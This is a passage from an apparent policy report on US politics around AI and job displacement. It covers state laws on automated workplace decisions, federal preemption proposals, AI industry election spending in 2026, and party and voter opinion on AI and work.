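
### Automated decisions in California and Colorado

The longest fights over AI in the workplace have been about employers' use of software to decide whom to hire, discipline or dismiss, rather than about job displacement. Rules on these decisions are not adaptation policy, because they do not help workers who have already lost their jobs. But they are the state employment laws that a broad federal override would affect most directly, and the evidence of who lobbied on them is much better.

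California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in September 2025. The bill would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). It would also have required employers to tell workers before using such systems and to give them a copy of certain data on request.

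The California Chamber of Commerce (2025) and 56 other organisations asked Newsom to veto the bill. They pointed out that it covered any tool that merely "assists" with a decision, so a small shop using scheduling software would have had to send notices. They added that the shop might not know who had built the software or what affected its results. These were reasonable objections to the wording. Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October for similar reasons. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), a law firm's note, quotes his objection to "overly broad restrictions" and reports that he thought forthcoming privacy rules would cover part of the problem. The Chamber thanked him for listening to a "broad, diverse coalition" (CalChamber (2025)).

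The coalition was broad, including grocers, hospitals, builders, wine-grape growers, car washes and dozens of local chambers of commerce. TechNet, which represents technology companies, was one of 57 signatories. The same-position claim predicts opposition from a few rich firms facing concentrated costs, but here the costs would have fallen on employers in every industry. These employers were already organised through trade associations they had belonged to for decades.

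In 2026 the legislature tried again with SB 947, which the Senate passed by 28 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 53 to 14, according to a press release from the California Senate. The bill covers only discipline and dismissal, which the Chamber's own letter had given as examples of decisions important enough to justify a notice, but the Chamber still opposed it. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the removal of workers' right to sue under the bill but still thought its scope too wide. Newsom signed it together with the layoff-notice law, so the veto had delayed the bill by just under a year and led to a weaker version. CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) reports that on the same day he did not sign several other AI bills that unions had backed.

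Colorado passed a law that went further, then delayed it. Its AI Act of May 2024 required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions, including hiring. Governor Jared Polis signed it with public reservations. The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Technology and business groups lobbied for changes and Polis supported a delay, while consumer groups and unions defended the law. In August 2025, talks failed over how to divide liability between companies that build AI systems and companies that use them, and legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026.

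The act never took effect in its original form. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department both sued over it, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

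| | New York's layoff question | California's SB 951 | California's SB 7 and SB 947 | Colorado's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem widely recognised | 2026 | 2026 | 2018 | 2018 |
| Proposed | January 2025 | Early 2026 | December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Enacted | Not a statute | September 2026 | September 2026, after a veto in October 2025 | May 2024 |
| In operation | March 2025 | Due July 2027 | Not by December 2026 | Never in its original form |
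| Weakened | Not applicable | Before passage | Before passage | August 2025 and May 2026 |

In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that marked down women, and the story made biased hiring software front-page news.

### The moratorium and the executive order

The broadest attempt at preemption was a clause in the 2025 budget bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House version would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, without setting federal rules to replace them. It exempted laws that treated AI like any other technology. The ban would have covered both Colorado's act and SB 7. A court might have let New York keep its question, because the question regulates what an employer writes on a form.

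Large technology companies lobbied for the moratorium. Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt, and 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed it. The public argument was mostly about children's safety, musicians' rights over their voices and the powers of the states, and very little about jobs. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the clause to tie it to federal broadband money, then agreed a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican. Blackburn backed out, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

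The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause, presumably because he could see that he had lost. With 53 Republican senators and no Democratic support, four defections were enough to defeat it. The defeat was still remarkable, because supporters needed only a simple majority for a budget bill, and a president of their own party was eager to sign it.

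President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money. Neither measure cancels a state law, and Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that the president has no authority to cancel one. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

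The order covers more than laws on building AI models, so rules on hiring and dismissal are possible targets. It may have contributed to Colorado's retreat, but legislators there had been trying to amend the act long before the order. Connecticut and California passed new laws on AI at work after Trump signed the order, so the threat of a lawsuit evidently did not deter them.

### Narrower proposals in 2026

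The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on 4 June 2026 would override fewer laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. For example, it would displace a California law on disclosing training data and move rules on the most advanced models from California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. It would not affect state laws on using AI, including limits on automated dismissal, or rules on layoff notices.

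Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The bill would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would bar states from adding obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves rules for companies that deploy AI, including employers. The House had not voted on it by mid-September, when 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

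Cruz was meanwhile negotiating a Senate bill with John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would override state AI laws, require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes, and let the government block unsafe releases, according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The senators had published no text, and the bill's effect on employment laws would depend on the wording.

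Trahan's plan of 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won the House, would preserve more of the states' power by making the federal rules a minimum. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, a state could keep a 24-hour deadline but not a 15-day one. It is less clear whether a state could keep a law that allowed 15 days but required reports on many more kinds of incident, because someone would have to decide whether that law was stronger or weaker than the federal one.

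| Attempt | State laws on building AI | State laws on using AI at work | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocked for up to ten years | Largely blocked | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Open to lawsuits | Open to lawsuits | No state law struck down |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Overridden for three years | Kept | Part of it introduced as the FRONTIER Act |
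| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overridden, extent unclear | Unclear | No text published |
| Trahan's plan, November 2026 | Stronger laws kept | Probably kept | Awaiting the new Congress |

### One rule or fifty

The case for preemption is strongest for rules on how models are built. A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so it can't easily make one version for California and another for Texas. In practice it must follow California's rules everywhere, even though people in Texas can't vote for the legislators who write them. Separate state rules also burden small companies most. If each state's law cost $100,000 in legal advice and paperwork, complying in all 50 states would cost $5 million, which OpenAI could easily afford but many start-ups could not.

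This argument is much weaker for employment. A layoff happens in a particular state, and employers already deal with different minimum wages, tax forms and notice periods. A company that closes offices in both New York and California can answer a question about automation on one form and explain the role of AI on the other. Laws conflict only when obeying one means breaking another, which rarely happens with disclosure rules. Differences between states still raise employers' costs, especially if states define "displacement" differently, but Congress could fix that with a common definition.

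Opponents of preemption reply that it would remove the only laws in force. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would make federal law a ceiling on state laws instead of a floor, even though states have acted on technology while Congress stalled. His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state, and AI companies' super PACs have taken up the issue in elections. The dispute is also about timing, because an override takes effect at once while federal rules can take years. The Volcker rule took 41 months from statute to final rule. If agencies took as long to write rules on AI, a three-year override would expire before the rules were ready.

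The case for letting states make their own laws is strongest where nobody yet knows what works. The question on New York's form produced no useful answers, and California can learn from that. A national law modelled on the form in 2025 would have repeated the mistake in all 50 states. But while states experiment, most workers are left with nothing, and a failed experiment helps only if another legislature pays attention to it.

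### Delay, or the threat of it

Colorado's AI law resembles the Dodd–Frank case. Legislators passed it, businesses fought over its details, and the state postponed and then weakened it. Of the cases here, it is also the closest match for the same-position claim, since AI companies were among its opponents and it stalled. But the law addressed discrimination, so it is only indirect evidence about help for displaced workers. The delay in enacting SB 7 was one year, much less than the decades that climate legislation took.

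Preemption has not delayed anything for displaced workers so far. If it succeeded, it would be an unusually large reversal, because a single vote in Congress could remove laws in many states. The attempt that most threatened employment laws failed, and the proposals with published texts since then would leave those laws in place. The Senate draft could change this, as could a court ruling that "developer" includes an employer that adapts a model for its own use.

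The dispute could help workers, because AI companies now want a law from Congress. That gives supporters of aid the kind of leverage that trade deals once gave supporters of Trade Adjustment Assistance. The June draft combined the override with modest provisions for workers, though the FRONTIER Act concentrates on the most advanced models. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard, and a Democratic Congress could demand better unemployment benefits in return. If the override expired every three years, the industry would need another vote to renew it, and workers' advocates could bargain again each time.

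## AI industry money in the 2026 US elections

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the rules. They worked mainly through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, Molly White, who tracks technology money in politics, counted $79 million of spending by AI committees on the 2026 federal elections (White, 2026). News reports often add the $170.5 million that cryptocurrency committees spent, for a total of about $250 million. Most of that total is crypto money, however, and the two industries spent in different places.

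### The committees and their donors

Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, supports light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity as donors.

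It is unclear how much the network raised. It had announced more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but White's newsletter, Citation Needed, lists only $80.8 million in contributions to the network's super PACs. Some of the difference may be pledges that donors had not yet paid. Brockman, for example, told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). Some of the money may also have gone to the network's non-profit arm, which does not have to name its donors.

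The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and opposes blocking state laws unless adequate federal ones replace them. Brad Carson, the former congressman who campaigned against preemption, helps lead it. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's non-profit, Public First Action, in February 2026, according to WYSU (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from using its money on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. The restriction may not matter much, since a gift that pays for other work frees up other donors' money for campaigns. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First for routing much of its funding through a group that can keep its donors secret.

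Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own committees, which concentrate on state elections, and it also backs a Californian committee with Google (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). White's $79 million figure covers only federal races, so it excludes this money. That is a significant gap, because nearly all recent laws on AI at work have come from state legislatures.

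If the same-position claim is right, a rich industry will spend its money resisting rules. Leading the Future fits that prediction, but the industry also funded support for stricter rules. By late June, committees that favoured stricter rules had spent nearly $28 million, against $22 million for those that favoured lighter ones, according to figures in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Anthropic may expect to gain from rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors.

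### How a committee can influence laws without winning races

A super PAC can deter more legislators than it can afford to attack. Suppose 40 legislators are considering sponsoring a tax on AI, and a super PAC can afford to attack two of them. Each has a 5% chance of becoming a target. If ten decide that the bill isn't worth the risk, the super PAC has deterred ten sponsors for the price of two campaigns. If the threat alone is enough to deter them, the super PAC spends nothing on attacks, and its influence won't appear in spending records.

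Adam Kovacevich, who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these committees are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". White made the same point to Michigan Public before the New York primary, saying that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI regulation.

The crypto industry showed how election spending might influence policy. In 2024 its main super PAC, Fairshake, claimed credit for defeating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had criticised crypto. The following year, Congress passed a law the industry wanted. A news article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office attributes the law to the spending, but President Trump had also promised to help the industry, so the timing is weak evidence that the spending caused the law to pass.

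Donors can also seek access to decision-makers. Records in Citation Needed's *Elections* show that AI companies and executives gave $108,887 to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Neither man needed help to keep his seat, but party leaders have much say over which bills get a vote. The records do not show what the donors asked for or whether they got it.

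Primaries for safe seats offer a cheaper way to gain allies. If a district always elects Republicans, the Republican primary decides who represents it, often for many years, and few people vote in it. Fox News reported that Leading the Future would spend $1.5 million on three candidates in such primaries. Of the 28 candidates the group had backed by the summer, 25 won their primaries, though many were incumbents who would probably have won anyway.

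Both networks largely avoided mentioning AI in their television and digital advertising, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). One advertisement, which cost about $372,000, praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and referred to technology only as a way to "defeat China" (Texas Tribune, 2026). The networks presumably expected voters to respond better to other subjects.

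### New York's 12th District

The most expensive AI contest was the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future made him a target in November 2025 and spent more than $8.1 million against him. Committees that favour regulation spent about $19 million supporting him, most of it from Public First. Together, the two sides spent about $27 million, roughly a third of what AI committees spent on all federal races. Sledge's figure of $21.3 million covers only the two main networks.

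Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had put $10 million behind him. Leading the Future had opposed Bores, but Lasher promised to pursue the same rules on AI, and told the AI companies that he would not be taking his "cues from either of you" on children, jobs or the environment. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result publicly.

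Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", in a news article carried by the campaign group Encode AI. He argued that his network had shown it could raise money, and that its pressure had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. He has a point about deterrence, although a group that had just spent so much on a losing candidate would be expected to present the result favourably. A legislator who watched the race would have learned that sponsoring an AI safety law could bring $8 million in attacks but also more than twice as much in support.

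A legislator who sponsored a tax on AI could not count on the same help. Public First backs safety and transparency rules but has not promised to defend legislators who want to tax AI companies, and one of those companies is among its main donors. A threat to spend $8 million against a legislator could be much more effective if no group spent money in the legislator's defence.

### The November results

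The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. White's guide divides the spending as follows:

| | AI committees | Crypto committees |
|---|---|---|
| Total spent | $79 million | $170.5 million |
| Seats | 68 | 100 |
| To help Democrats | $50.2 million | $45 million |
| To help Republicans | $28.8 million | $125.5 million |
| Most expensive contest | New York's 12th District primary, about $27 million | Ohio Senate race, $64 million |

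Together, the committees entered 171 contests, counting primaries and general elections separately. The outcome was never in doubt in 105 of them. But 72% of the money went to 44 competitive races, where most of it backed losing candidates, according to the 13 November analysis *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

Crypto accounts for most of that result. In competitive general elections and those where they backed an underdog, crypto committees spent $69.5 million on the losing side and $13.5 million on the winning side. Nearly all the losing money went to Ohio, where Brown won back a Senate seat despite the $64 million spent to stop him. AI committees had mostly stayed out of such races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the two main networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

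A rough count from the race-by-race list in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) shows that, in the competitive races called by 4 November, AI committees had put about $7 million behind candidates who lost and just under $2 million behind candidates who won. The count excludes a North Carolina race with AI money on both sides and includes some money spent on primaries that the eventual losers had won. More than half of the $7 million backed Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

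All six losing candidates in this count were Republicans, in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere. Geraghty (2026), in *Why Republicans Lost the 2026 Midterms*, blames the Iran war, tariffs, rising prices and Trump's unpopularity. AI money may have helped these candidates a little, or hurt them, but their losses don't show which. National Journal's *The problem with analyzing a tsunami election* (2026) makes the general point that such a result provides little evidence of what else voters want.

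Even so, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its own successes included Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost to Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of the state's AI Act. But it also backed a losing Republican in Alabama, and most Republicans supported by either network in close races lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

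Fairshake preferred to measure its success by races won, and its spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93, about 92%. White found that its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. A committee can therefore raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are already likely to win.

White thinks the losses will weaken these committees, since much of their power in Congress comes from members' fear of them. That seems right for the crypto industry, which made an example of Brown in 2024 but then failed to keep him out of Congress. It is less clear for AI, because Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left after the election, enough to repeat its campaign against Bores twice.

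### Data centres and quiet politics

The industry did worst in votes on local ballot measures. On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 measures to restrict data centre construction in various ways, and went against the industry in 40. Data centres use large amounts of electricity and water, and people who live nearby tend to worry about bills, noise and pollution. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, mainly for environmental and quality-of-life reasons.

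The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers an explanation for this pattern in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted, mainly because few voters paid attention. Politicians then had little reason to spend time on the subject, and deferred to business lobbyists who understood it better. When voters do pay attention to an issue, politicians can gain votes by opposing business, and the lobbyists' expertise counts for less. Culpepper considers lobbying and expertise more important sources of business power than campaign donations.

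The data-centre votes fit the theory, but they are not a clean test of it, because salience and a direct vote both favoured the opponents of data centres and their effects cannot be separated. Residents put the question on the ballot, or persuaded local officials to do so, because many of them already cared about it. They also voted on it directly, whereas a bill in Congress faces several veto points where an industry can stop it even when most voters oppose the industry.

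Candidate elections are an awkward case for Culpepper's theory, because heavy election spending can draw attention to a subject that an industry would rather keep quiet. AI was not very salient to voters. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that it had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. The theory predicts that business should do well when salience is low, and Leading the Future's record in the primaries is at least consistent with that. But Andrews used the data-centre issue against her opponent, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won. If Culpepper is right, the super PACs may have weakened the industry's position by making AI a campaign issue.

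The AI industry spends more on lobbying, which is less visible, than on elections. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. This is well above the $79 million that AI committees spent on federal races in the whole election cycle, though a lobbying contract that mentions AI may also cover other matters. Fortune (2026) reports that six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

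The AI developers still spend little by comparison, but their spending is growing quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying and OpenAI $1.2 million, together 23% more than in the first quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards.

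The election results therefore support only half of Culpepper's argument, because money did not win the contests voters followed most closely. The results do not show what lobbyists achieve when a committee is deciding which bills to consider or an agency is drafting a definition, where he would expect business to win. The banks' success in raising the threshold for supervising derivatives dealers, an issue few voters had heard of, is better evidence for the other half.

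### Jobs or electricity bills

Very little of this was about displaced workers. The two networks fought over safety rules and preemption, and the local measures dealt with land, electricity and water. The industry could lose a vote on a data centre and still win one on wage insurance, because residents who oppose a data centre nearby may not want to pay for displaced workers' benefits.

Jobs did come up in the elections. One of Public First's super PACs is called Jobs and Democracy, and Lasher mentioned jobs in his victory speech. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, went furthest. He called AI the most important issue of the election, according to Curi, and tied it to jobs and the cost of living. He won, although a conservative AI group had spent just over $1 million supporting his opponent, Mike Rogers. His victory is weak evidence that voters will reward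 a candidate for promising to help displaced workers, because he also wanted a new federal agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, and attacked Rogers for having Elon Musk's support. Other Democrats also won difficult Senate races that night without making AI their main issue.

Data centres are also an easier target than layoffs. Neighbours can organise against a proposed data centre before construction starts, because it has an address and a planning application. A company needs no permit to stop hiring junior staff, so voters have no decision to put on a ballot. The anger about data centres might carry over to jobs if local campaigners also use the groups they have built to demand help for workers. Less encouragingly, Congress might respond with rules on electricity prices and building permits, which would address what voters complained about in 2026 but do nothing for people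 who lose their jobs.

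## What parties and voters say about AI and work

Polarisation could block help for displaced workers even if no company lobbied against it. By 2010, no Republican senator would support cap-and-trade, so its supporters could not get the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Wage insurance would face the same obstacle if Republicans came to see it as a Democratic cause. There are signs of a partisan split over AI in general, but far fewer of one over helping displaced workers, partly because few politicians have said anything about the issue.

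### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches that members of 33 national parliaments gave between January 2023 and April 2026. They first used keyword lists in many languages to find 19,411 speeches that mentioned AI, automation or related technologies. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to classify whether each speech concerned work, whether the speaker saw AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what response the speaker proposed. They did not give the model the speaker's party. This left 5,317 speeches about AI and work, or about one in 285 of the total. A human coder checked 538 speeches and reached the same result as the model on whether they concerned AI and work in 97.8% of cases. Agreement on the proposed responses was somewhat lower.

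| Response | Examples | Share of all responses proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and adoption | Infrastructure, support for firms, a public AI strategy | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | A say for workers, limits on surveillance, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours | 2.3% |

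The 2.3% figure understates interest in adaptation policy because it leaves out retraining. But fewer than half of the training proposals were about reskilling employees, and the rest were about schools or producing more AI researchers. Reskilling and compensation together made up about 12% of the proposals. Robot taxes also count as regulation here, even if the speaker wanted to spend the revenue on displaced workers.

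Even so, compensation rarely came up. The researchers counted 125 mentions, more than a third of which concerned shorter working hours. That leaves about 80 mentions of income support in 40 months, or two a month across all 33 parliaments.

### How the parties differ

Parties of all kinds talk about AI and work at similar rates, but they describe it very differently:

| Party family | Effect of AI on work | Usual response |
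|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Overwhelmingly a threat | Regulation |
| Greens | More often a threat | Regulation and investment equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity equally | Investment |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats | Mostly an opportunity | Investment |
| Radical right | Mostly an opportunity | Investment |

About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view called AI a threat to work. Among liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties, 80–86% of such speeches mentioned opportunities and about a third mentioned threats. (A speech could do both.)

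The radical right's position is surprising, because earlier research found that workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for these parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that radical-right politicians find it easier to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind than about workplace rules. Other issues may also win them more support. In an experiment by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was technology than when it was offshoring.

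This could change if many of these parties' voters lost their jobs, and benefits might not prevent the change. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, funded the survey. One worker in five said they would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. Workers who expected AI to harm their industry were more likely to believe that the political system is "rigged", and this link was stronger among those who valued their jobs for more than the money, though the survey cannot show that one caused the other. If people want their work as well as their wages, a politician may win more votes by promising to save jobs than by promising to compensate people for losing them. American union leaders showed a similar preference for saving jobs when they dismissed Trade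 Adjustment Assistance as "burial insurance".

Parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, even after controlling for party family, country and year. Some of the Democrats' current hostility to AI may therefore come from being out of power, and a Democratic president might speak of it more favourably.

### Why speeches are not votes

A legislator can praise retraining without voting to pay for it, and governments can create benefits with little debate. The dictionaries also miss relevant speeches, such as one that argues for higher unemployment benefits without mentioning AI or automation, although those benefits would help people displaced by AI just as much. In countries with two chambers, the study covers only the lower one, so the American data leave out the Senate, where Wyden, Kelly, Hawley and Warner sit.

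The speeches are still good evidence of which disagreements parties have made public. Parties disagree about regulating AI but have hardly begun to disagree about compensating displaced workers. That should leave room for a deal on compensation, since few politicians would have to abandon a public position. But we can infer little from this about how they would vote once a bill specified the cost. Funding a benefit with a tax on AI would also make the dispute about regulation, on which the parties have already taken sides, part of the debate.

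### An experiment with political messages

Another way to study polarisation is to give voters political messages and see whether they move apart. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, did this with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some participants read no message, and the others read one of three statements by a fictitious politician:

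- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Among the 3,304 people who read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. About 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions, which were also optimistic, pessimistic and balanced. The statements changed these answers by the following numbers of percentage points:

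| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentioned job losses in their reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The paper's subtitle says that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential", but only the optimistic and balanced statements had that effect. A politician who warned about job losses would have raised demand for intervention without making people less willing to sign.

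Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3%, or roughly 340 people, did so on Change.org. Some of the gap arose because the survey gave the link only at the end. The researchers also could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows effects on people's intention to sign, not on whether they signed. The 3% may be the more useful number for a legislator deciding whether to take a risk for displaced workers. It also fits Olson's argument about large groups, since even signing a petition takes some effort.

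The researchers also found that the messages reduced polarisation, which they measured as the share of signers who chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition over the balanced one. This differs from the word's meaning in American politics. Among people who read no statement, about 36% of those willing to sign chose the balanced petition. The balanced statement raised this share by about six percentage points and the optimistic one by about four, while the pessimistic one had no clear effect. People who started with a firm view tended to move towards the middle when they read the opposite case.

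This is encouraging, but it does not show that AI would avoid becoming a partisan issue. The fictitious politician had no party, and voters might react very differently to the pessimistic statement from a Democrat they disliked or the optimistic one from President Trump. The effects on policy views had also disappeared about two months later, when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again. And the statements increased polarisation in some groups, including people over 65 and people in occupations highly exposed to AI, a group that will grow as AI spreads to more occupations.

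Based on their results, Battiston and colleagues think politicians have avoided the subject because the public is moderate and an extreme position would gain them little. That explanation made more sense in 2024. Since then, politicians have proposed taxing AI companies and making employers report AI layoffs, and American voters have become more worried.

### American opinion by party

In June 2025, Democrats and Republicans were one percentage point apart in their concern about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, but they already differed widely in how far they trusted the United States to regulate it. Polls from 2026 show larger gaps. The figures below come from the Pew survey, an Axios-Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), an AP-NORC poll described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too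 fast* (2026), and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Opinion | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| AI will harm their career or wages | May 2026 | 40% | 32% | 8 points |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
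| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

The questions differ, so the table does not prove that the gap grew from one point to more than 20 in 15 months. A Republican can be concerned about AI without calling its risks "very serious". But the two large gaps come from separate polls in the same month, and wording is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

Republicans and Democrats still agree on protecting workers. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that protecting the country's workers should be an extremely or very important priority for the government's AI policy, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. Among other aims, Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing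 too fast*).

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. But Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic lead among likely voters that month. If the Democrats gain a lasting advantage, Republicans will have less reason to help them pass a bill and share the credit.

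Americans also increasingly expect job losses. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Fewer feared for their own jobs. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. If most workers expect other people to lose their jobs, they may sympathise with displaced workers but be less willing to pay to support them.

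Support seems to fall when a question names who pays. In a June 2026 poll of working-class voters, 84% supported free training for workers displaced by AI, while a smaller but still large majority, 69%, supported a tax on large companies that replace workers, with the money going to an unemployment fund, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested 79 economic policies and found that 61 had more supporters than opponents even after people had read brief arguments on both sides, though a few sentences of opposing argument are much weaker than a year of advertising. Groups that campaign for such policies paid for or helped to run both polls, and neither published account divides the results by party.

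Despite worry about AI, it was not a leading issue in the midterms. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for everything else. Some who chose the economy may have been thinking of AI and jobs, but most of them also said they were concerned about petrol and grocery prices.

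### How climate opinion split

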